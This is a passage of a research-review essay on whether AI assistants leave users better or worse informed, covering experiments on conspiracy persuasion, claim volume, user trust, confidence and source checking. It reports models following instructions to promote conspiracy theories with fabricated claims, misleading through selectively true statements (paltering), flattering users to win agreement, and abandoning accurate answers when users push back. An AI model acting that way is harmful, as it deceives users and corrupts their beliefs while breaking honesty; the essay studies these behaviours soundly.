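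People did not lose trust in AI after a model misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information and was more collaborative. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the model argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 when it argued against it. That difference is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about it. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, ratings and trust were higher after debunking, which contradicts the abstract.

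Correction worked well. After the misleading conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information, then talked to a second model that rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant with the theory about aircraft ended at 10%. But participants heard within minutes that they had been deceived, and from the researchers who had deceived them. Someone who gets a wrong answer at home may never hear that it was wrong, and the experiments did not measure how well correction works after someone has believed a false claim for weeks.

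### What a rule about accuracy changes

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at debunking them. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that a fact-checking system rated clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The rule worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations meant to promote a conspiracy, the model did not argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model followed its instructions but persuaded only 64% as well as the unrestricted version, which would be a rise of about 7.6 points. Together these give

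(0.852 × 7.6) − (0.148 × 14.4) = 4.3,

which is close to the measured 4.6. On these figures, the weaker arguments and the conversations in which the model did not argue for the conspiracy each account for about half of the improvement.

The remaining rise shows that checking claims one by one doesn't fully prevent a model from misleading people. A model can mention that a government really ran a secret programme decades ago, omit how it differs from the alleged one, and leave the listener to conclude that the alleged one was real too. The researchers call this use of true statements to create a false impression paltering. In each of the first three experiments, arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

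Even without a special rule, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21.4% of conversations when told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each followed the instruction at least 88% of the time. A company can therefore build a powerful model that mostly won't follow such an instruction, but in early 2026 most of the leading models would. This behaviour can also change quickly, and Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with a newer version while the experiment was still running.

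### Persuasion by volume

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests why false arguments did so well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, about one of 707 political issues. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

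The British conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. *Just the Facts* is compatible with both figures. Its single message kept 79% of the effect of a conversation, but the margin of error runs from 58% to 101%, so a conversation could have been anywhere from no better than the message to about 70% better. That message also replied to the person's own reasons, which a fixed text could not do. A month after the British conversations, 36% to 42% of the change remained.

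The researchers gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and packing in facts and evidence. Packing in facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

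Most of what the models claimed was accurate, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | More persuasive | 62%, against 78% with other strategies |
| Choosing the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
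| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
| Training open models to imitate earlier successful conversations | No reliable change | +4.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Such a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points, but that rate is a correlation, and other differences between the strategies may contribute.

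The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The fourth conspiracy experiment had a similar result. Among the three models that usually complied, Gemini had the highest share of false claims when arguing for the theories (88.6%) and Claude had the lowest (40.7%), yet Claude raised belief more than Gemini did. A comparison of three models is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that false claims make a model more persuasive.

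These were mostly questions of policy, which have no true answer, so the British study does not directly compare truth with falsehood. Its result is compatible with that of Luettgau and colleagues, whose persuasive version of GPT-4o left people as well informed as the ordinary version did. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the one opinion the model was arguing for, while Luettgau and colleagues tested whether people could tell true statements from false ones across a whole topic. Luettgau's model argued for a randomly chosen side, so any changes in belief that favoured one side could have cancelled out in the average. The model was also told to stay accurate, and the people who used it were compared with people who had talked to another version of GPT-4o, not with people who had no conversation.

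### Does truth have an advantage?

There is a reasonable argument that assistants should be more persuasive when arguing for truths than for falsehoods. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do. Once a model can easily produce arguments for either side, the side with the better arguments should win.

The argument depends on listeners being able to tell good evidence from an imitation of it, and for an unfamiliar claim they mostly can't, at least during the conversation. An invented laboratory result and a real one look the same to someone who knows neither the laboratory nor the field. Goldman described the same problem with human experts. If a model can make a claim equally convincing whether it is true or false, the multiplier in Goldman's ratio is 1, and listeners learn nothing about whether the claim is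 true from finding the argument convincing.

The average changes in belief are evidence against truth having a natural advantage. Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further towards the conspiracies than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse. But in the first experiment, large changes were more common when the assistant argued for the truth. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour of a conspiracy. True arguments more often led people to abandon a theory, while false ones more often persuaded them that there might be something in it.

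Debunking also changed what people would say in public more than arguing for the theory did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with each assistant, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful when a mistake could embarrass them. That could slow the spread of a false claim, although the posts were imaginary and the people who stayed silent still came to believe it more.

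The success of corrections is weaker evidence for truth's advantage than it seems, because the correction came second and with a warning that the first model had misled people. To show that truth is more persuasive, researchers would also have to let a misleading model argue after an accurate one, without telling people which was which. These experiments did not include that test.

Safeguards make a larger difference than any of this. Suppose a person discusses a false theory with an assistant that argues against it with probability h and for it otherwise. With standard GPT-4o, the conversation makes beliefs more accurate on average only if

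12.9h > 11.9(1 − h),

which means h must be above 48%. When the model has to be accurate, the figures are 11.0 and 4.6, and h need only be above about 29%. The rule gives truth an advantage that it did not have on its own, because it limits what the false side can use.

One group of researchers produced much of this evidence. David Rand co-wrote the original debunking study, the experiments on unfolding events, the experiments with misleading models and the British study. Nyhan's replications and work by Ballot and colleagues support the finding that chatbots can debunk conspiracy theories. It would help if other researchers also checked the comparison between true and false arguments.

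### Assistants that nobody has told to mislead

ChatGPT and Claude are not usually instructed to promote conspiracies, and the chatbots in NPR's test mostly debunked false stories. For most people, the experiments with misleading models therefore show what could happen if a company, or someone who builds a service on its model, gave it such instructions. That does not require an expensive system. Hackenburg and colleagues trained an open model, small enough to run on a laptop, to be at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

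Ordinary assistants also defend falsehoods without being instructed to. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, 15 models abandoned accurate answers about climate change after users pushed back (IBTimes UK, *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, 2026). A user who already half believes a claim can therefore get an assistant to support it by disputing its answer. Poor search results can also lead an assistant to support a false claim. In both cases the assistant may give as many details for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the experiments suggest that those details would persuade people. GPT-5.1's wrong verdicts also persuaded people in He and colleagues' experiments.

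Someone who asks an assistant one question and reads a two-sentence answer will see fewer claims, true or false, than the British participants did, and will probably be persuaded less. Those participants were paid, and they talked for an average of nine minutes to a model that kept arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such a conversation.

Paltering may be the most relevant danger for a careful user. An assistant that has found mostly one-sided sources can write an answer in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is wrong. A reader who checks each fact against its source will find no mistake, because the answer misleads through what it leaves out.

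## Can users tell when an assistant is wrong?

A wrong answer does little harm if the user notices the mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments testing how often people notice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions with definite solutions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to choose which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size.

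Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent support. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, so each group saw a different track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another participant instead of an assistant.

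The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
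| 4. Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the most demanding test. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen the correct answers to the first four questions, an assistant that had been wrong on all four persuaded 21%, compared with 67% for one that had been right on all four. Among those who had not seen them, the earlier errors did not make the assistant less persuasive. It persuaded 48% after four wrong answers and 38% after four right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

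Seeing the correct answers protected people from a bad assistant but made them more likely to accept a good assistant's first mistake. With this feedback, the good assistant persuaded 67% of people to give up a correct answer for a false one, which is also a poor result. Without it, the same assistant persuaded only 38%.

People did not need to build up trust before following an assistant. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in their first conversation, when it had no track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

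In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Even participants who knew an assistant was unreliable could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

### People, hints and conversations

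In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The comparison therefore does not show that people trust an assistant more than a doctor or a fact-checker. A good record also did little to make the human advisers more persuasive, perhaps because their explanations were weak even when their answers were right.

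The third experiment also tested a hint, in which the assistant stated its answer without giving reasons. In the fifth round, hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. Most of the assistant's influence over confident people therefore came from its arguments, which in this round were always for something false.

These rates are much higher than in the persuasion studies in the previous section, and they probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The first three experiments used psychology students, and the third had around 50 in each group. The researchers didn't pay participants for accuracy, and the topic of billiard balls matters little to most people. The assistant was instructed to defend its answer, whereas an ordinary assistant that has made a mistake by accident may back down when a user questions it. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after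 the conversation, so some people may have changed their minds again later.

### What gives a mistake away

People who already knew something about a question were harder to mislead. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not explain the result. Among people who had been 90% confident in their first answer, the assistant succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. The gap was about one point among those who had been 50% confident. People who ask about an unfamiliar claim are usually more like the second group.

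People accepted true answers more often than false ones only in conversation. With bare hints, they were about as likely to accept either, so hearing the argument for a false answer seems to have helped some of them find its flaws. But rejecting a false answer did not make them warier of the assistant. People in the third experiment who never saw the correct answers rejected many false answers early on, then followed the always-wrong assistant at least as readily as others followed the always-right one.

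Participants who rated themselves as more experienced in a subject answered more questions correctly at the start, but the assistant persuaded them just as often. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, was a better predictor of persuasion. The chance of being persuaded fell by 3.9 points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. The effect is small, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found the same tendency among 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems.

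Of the tactics the assistants used, flattery had the strongest link with success. When an assistant flattered someone in its opening message, the odds that the person later agreed were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, and assistants may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. Flattery is also not essential, since GPT-5 was very persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

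Assistants sometimes exposed their own mistakes. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned the claim in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, assistants gave up 8% of the false answers they had to defend. In conversations where they did so, they persuaded 8% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71% in the rest.

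Users of an older model relied heavily on clues like this. In a summer 2023 experiment, Si and colleagues asked people how they had reached the right verdict when GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong. In 41% of cases, the participants had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labelled a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models may offer fewer such clues, since GPT-5 never abandoned its position in 702 conversations.

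### Why contested claims come without feedback

In the experiments with feedback, people learned the correct answer within minutes and from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why this seldom happens elsewhere. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to spot errors themselves. The results of following advice may take months to appear and usually have many causes. Some questions, including many about history and politics, never get a decisive answer.

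Contested claims have all of these problems. If a cancer patient takes ginger alongside chemotherapy on an assistant's advice and recovers, the recovery doesn't show whether the ginger helped. A voter who accepts a wrong answer about the effect of a tax may never hear of a study that would correct it, and if one appears, other economists may dispute it. When sources disagree, people also have to decide which correction to believe, which the participants did not have to do.

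Users judge an assistant mostly by answers they can check, as the first section noted. If they extend that trust to a disputed claim, they are in much the same position as the people who had seen the assistant answer four questions correctly. Of those people, 67% then accepted its first false answer, on the fifth question. The experiments did not directly test whether trust carries over to disputed claims, because all five questions were of the same kind.

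Other evidence suggests that feedback helps but does not solve the problem. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this group rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty advice, compared with 20% among the others. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

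### Confidence that outruns accuracy

People who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an assistant affects how often people do this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered nearly all the questions incorrectly. In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without the assistant and 3% when they could consult it.

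A further experiment also measured confidence. Without the assistant, participants answered 28% of questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With it, they answered 10% correctly and their average confidence was 75.9. Offering ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised accuracy with the assistant to 17%, but confidence was still 73.5.

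The advice had a similar effect whether or not people had asked for it. When the assistant's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 frequently answered these questions correctly, so the loss of accuracy results from the study's design. People's greater readiness to answer is more worrying, because for many contested claims the best answer is that nobody knows yet.

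An assistant could help by showing when it is unsure. When a language model picks an answer, it assigns a probability to each option, and right answers tend to get higher probabilities. Users normally see only the text, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information the text conveys. In their experiments, 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

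In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75–78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants' estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59–60% of the time. The models' prose left out most of the information that their probabilities contained about which answers were reliable.

Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This finding calls for some caution, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50–63% of them correctly, and people used to better results would naturally have guessed too high.

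Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers seem to have taken length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long explanations, since companies tune models on the replies people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Once a model has given an answer, it may also write whatever best supports that answer.

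People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, though. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and the experiment gave them no other sources to consult. For an unfamiliar claim, a warning is mostly useful as a reason to check other sources or suspend judgement.

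Tone can have the same effect as length. In the experiment with the ginger claim, Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found that a conversational reply made false health information more credible by weakening what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. The reply sounded more like a person, so people were less inclined to apply their usual doubts about machines.

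The researchers also tried four versions of the interface: no way of verifying the reply, a small warning icon, an optional verification button, and a button that people had to press before continuing. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. They may already have been more suspicious than those who ignored it, which could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

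### How an assistant helps and harms at once

The experiment by Si and colleagues provides measured rates for the assisted-accuracy formula in the first section. It used claims from Wikipedia that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 explained whether each claim was true and was right about 78% of them. Instead of these explanations, another group read ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, which stood in for search results.

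| Help | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

(The last overall figure is calculated from the other two in its row.)

With GPT-3.5's explanation, the formula gives

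(0.78 × 0.87) + (0.22 × 0.35) = 0.76,

which is close to the measured 74%. Without help, the same sum gives 58%. Out of 1,000 claims, people with the explanation would judge about 203 more correctly where GPT-3.5 was right and about 31 fewer where it was wrong. They would be much better informed on the whole, yet worse off than with no help on more than a fifth of the claims.

People also worked faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half with the passages. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones don't seem to have made them pause. Many said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation, or found it convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

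Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance because people could no longer just adopt a verdict. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it got right, partly because GPT-3.5 could write a plausible case for a falsehood. If these rates held for other models, showing both sides would be the better choice only when the assistant was right less than 60% of the time. Even then, showing the passages would work as well or better.

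The pattern does not depend on that one model or on Wikipedia claims. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether their chatbot was right. In their first study, access to it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with gains of 26 and losses of 14 in the table above. At 25 and 15, the average effect is zero when

25p = 15(1 − p),

so the chatbot would help on average if it were right more than 37.5% of the time. That is a very low bar, and an assistant could clear it while being wrong more often than right. One might expect people to stop following an assistant that bad, but the participants who never saw the correct answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not.

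### Are rarer mistakes harder to notice?

Assistants in late 2026 make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but users may be worse at catching those that remain. That possibility is an inference from related evidence, because no study here compares how well people detect errors by, for example, an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time.

Some of the evidence comes from research on people who monitor equipment or screens for rare events. They detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which summarises this research but itself tests language models. A person who asks an assistant a few questions a day is not keeping watch in the same way, so the comparison is loose.

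A second reason would apply even to a perfectly attentive user. Such a user might notice something odd in 60% of an assistant's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones will seem odd, so an odd answer is wrong 60% of the time and worth checking. If only 20 are wrong, 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones will seem odd, so an odd answer is wrong only 11% of the time. A sensible person might then stop checking, even though the clue is as informative as before.

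The experiments with feedback are the closest to a direct test. In the first, when the assistant argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96% of people who had seen it be right every time and 71% of those who had seen it be right half the time. Each group had fewer than 25 people, and the accuracy of two modern assistants differs by far less than 100% and 50%. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. This suggests that a good record makes people less watchful only if they know about it.

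An assistant that made fewer mistakes would still do less harm in total. In the example from Si and colleagues, GPT-3.5's errors led to about 31 additional wrong judgements per 1,000 claims. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would make 50 errors per 1,000 claims. Even if users caught none of them, this would add only about 25 wrong judgements, because users would have misjudged the other 25 or so claims on their own.

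That reassurance depends on the assistant being right 95% of the time about the claims in question. The retrieval system in *Althea* did far worse on claims with mixed or insufficient evidence than on those that fact-checkers had clearly refuted. An assistant that is rarely wrong on everyday questions could be wrong much more often on disputed ones, where users are least likely to find out that it was wrong.

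## Do users check the sources or stop at the answer?

A reader who can't spot a mistake in an answer might still find it by following the links that most assistants now provide. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, gave no instructions about references, and recorded how often the students moved the cursor over a reference or clicked on it. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

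ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if students opened 12% of them, they opened about one page per answer. One well-chosen page can be enough, but students were also satisfied with assistants that cited poor sources, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study was very small, and many of the questions were uncontroversial, such as why leaves change colour in the fall.

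Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers many more people in their everyday browsing. It analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

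Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The comparison is weakened by a difference in the kinds of search: summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a simple question may need only a sentence. The summaries may therefore have caused only part of the difference in clicks. The 1% figure doesn't depend on the comparison, although it may be slightly low because Pew matched only the first three links in each summary.

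People may also click less on one page but explore more elsewhere. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday use of chatbots alongside the open web and found signs that chatbot users explore more. This is a correlation, and curious people may be more likely to use chatbots.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether access to web search protects people from an assistant's mistakes. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 automatically gave an answer to each question, and three of its answers were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with one click or use any other source, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

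The researchers wrote most of the questions themselves and chose ones on which sources conflict. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many websites name Asian elephants, which recognised themselves in a better-known 2006 study. When the chatbot was meant to give a wrong answer, it said elephants.

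The chatbot influenced participants' answers even though they could consult other sources. After adjusting for other differences, the odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. On ordinary web pages, 82 participants looked up all six questions, 63 looked up none, and 54 looked up only some, although 115 said in written comments that they checked selectively.

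Participants were no more likely to consult other sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This fits the finding in the previous section that people notice few mistakes from the answer alone. People who check only suspicious-looking answers will miss plausible errors, some of which they would catch if they checked every answer.

The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. They nearly always found pages themselves, which is closer to lateral reading than clicking on the chatbot's references would be. Click rates on references therefore understate how much people check.

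People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at outside sources. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an existing attitude that drives the decision to check, but they measured it after the task. Checking may also have lowered participants' trust by showing them that the chatbot was often wrong.

### A warmer tone

Half of the experiment tested the chatbot's manner. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from slightly above 1 to nearly 4, so the effect could be trivial or large.

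The results of Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth may make people agree with a chatbot more in general, which helps when its answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. They stress that warmth increased agreement significantly only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect was almost the same when it was right, with the odds of agreement about 1.9 times as high, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth also did not detectably reduce the share of correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

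Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked, and only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust an answer. If the effect is real, it probably occurs when people choose between conflicting sources, and they may not notice it.

### Does a second assistant help?

Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, answered more questions correctly, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that people could verify answers with other AI tools.

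The data don't show that consulting another AI caused the higher accuracy. Participants chose whether to do so, and those who did may have been more careful or better at judging answers in general. If a second AI source helps, a person should do better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. Comparisons within each person showed no difference (an estimate of 0.00, compared with 0.29 for the difference between people). The higher accuracy seems to come from other differences between people who consult several AI tools and people who don't.

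Even this comparison is not conclusive, because people may consult more sources on questions they find difficult, which would hide a real benefit. The same problem applies to web search, so the study does not show that searching is useless either. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a second assistant, a search engine or neither.

People were, however, somewhat more accurate on questions where they sent more follow-up messages than usual to the original chatbot. This too is a correlation, but the chatbot may have corrected some of its own mistakes, since it could search the web when it replied.

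Yazan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which participants could consult other sources. Those who searched the web were less likely to follow the AI blindly and were more accurate. But participants with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

### Checking an answer against its own source

Links can reassure people who never open them. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, interviewed 20 people, mostly students, as they used Microsoft's Copilot to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Seeing citations was usually enough to convince them that a plausible answer was accurate. One participant said there was no reason to spend more time on the website if the answer gave the necessary information.

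Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and did open a citation, which seemed to come from a health service trust. The page described Sage and Thyme, a training course on how to talk to people in distress. The participant first defended the claim because it sounded logical, then began to wonder whether it was true. Someone who saw only the link would have thought a health authority supported the answer.

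Most participants knew that assistants make mistakes and said they would check anything with real consequences. But many would check with a search engine, even though they believed Copilot had produced its answer by searching and summarising the top results. If the reader relies on the same few pages as the assistant, they can catch places where the assistant misread them, but not errors in the pages themselves. A reader who looks further down the results, or searches for the organisation behind a page, can still learn something new.

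People also check more when someone tells them to and gives them a way to do it. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to use GPT-5.3, web search or both, and told them all to verify what they found. The students worked on two problems about after-sales rules in online shopping while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

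| Measure | GPT-5.3 only | Web search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to confirm a claim with a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Students who revised their answer | 31% | 59% | 78% |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Total time | 24.2 min | 29.1 min | 26.8 min |
| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

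Students with both GPT-5.3 and a search engine checked at least as much as those with only a search engine, and took less time. So having an assistant does not in itself stop people from checking. The low figures for students with GPT-5.3 alone are less informative, because the researchers did not let them open outside pages, so they could at most ask the assistant for another source. The scores also partly reflected the quality of students' sources, which put this group at a disadvantage.

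### Have people stopped too soon?

Users who click few links and do little checking have not necessarily stopped too soon, because the unread pages may only have repeated the answer. One sign that a user did stop too soon is that their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Another is that they correct their verdict when they see the evidence they left unread.

A rise in confidence is the weaker sign, because people can also become overconfident by reading a lot of poor material. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, for example, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four health questions and an interface with web search on one side and a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which did not cite sources, on the other. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials.

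| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (no) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (no) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Across the four questions, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 64% to 61%, while average confidence rose from 2.5 to 5.5. On the antioxidants and traction questions, people became less accurate but much more confident. The confidence ratings suggest that people guessed many of their early correct answers but not their later wrong ones.

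The chatbot alone cannot explain the poor results on the two questions that went badly, because most people used both tools on them, and some read a good deal before reaching the wrong answer. At first sight, the two tools also seem equally good. People who used only the chatbot ended up right on 13 of 17 tasks (76%), and those who used only web search on 20 of 26 (77%).

But people chose which tool to use, and they mostly relied on the chatbot alone for the easier questions. Almost everyone got those questions, on sealants and melatonin, right, so we can work out the results for the harder pair, on antioxidants and traction, from the published totals. On the harder pair, people who used only web search were right five or six times out of 11, those who used both tools five or six times out of 29, and those who used only the chatbot at most once out of four. These numbers are far too small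 to show which tool was better, but they don't support the idea that the two did equally well.

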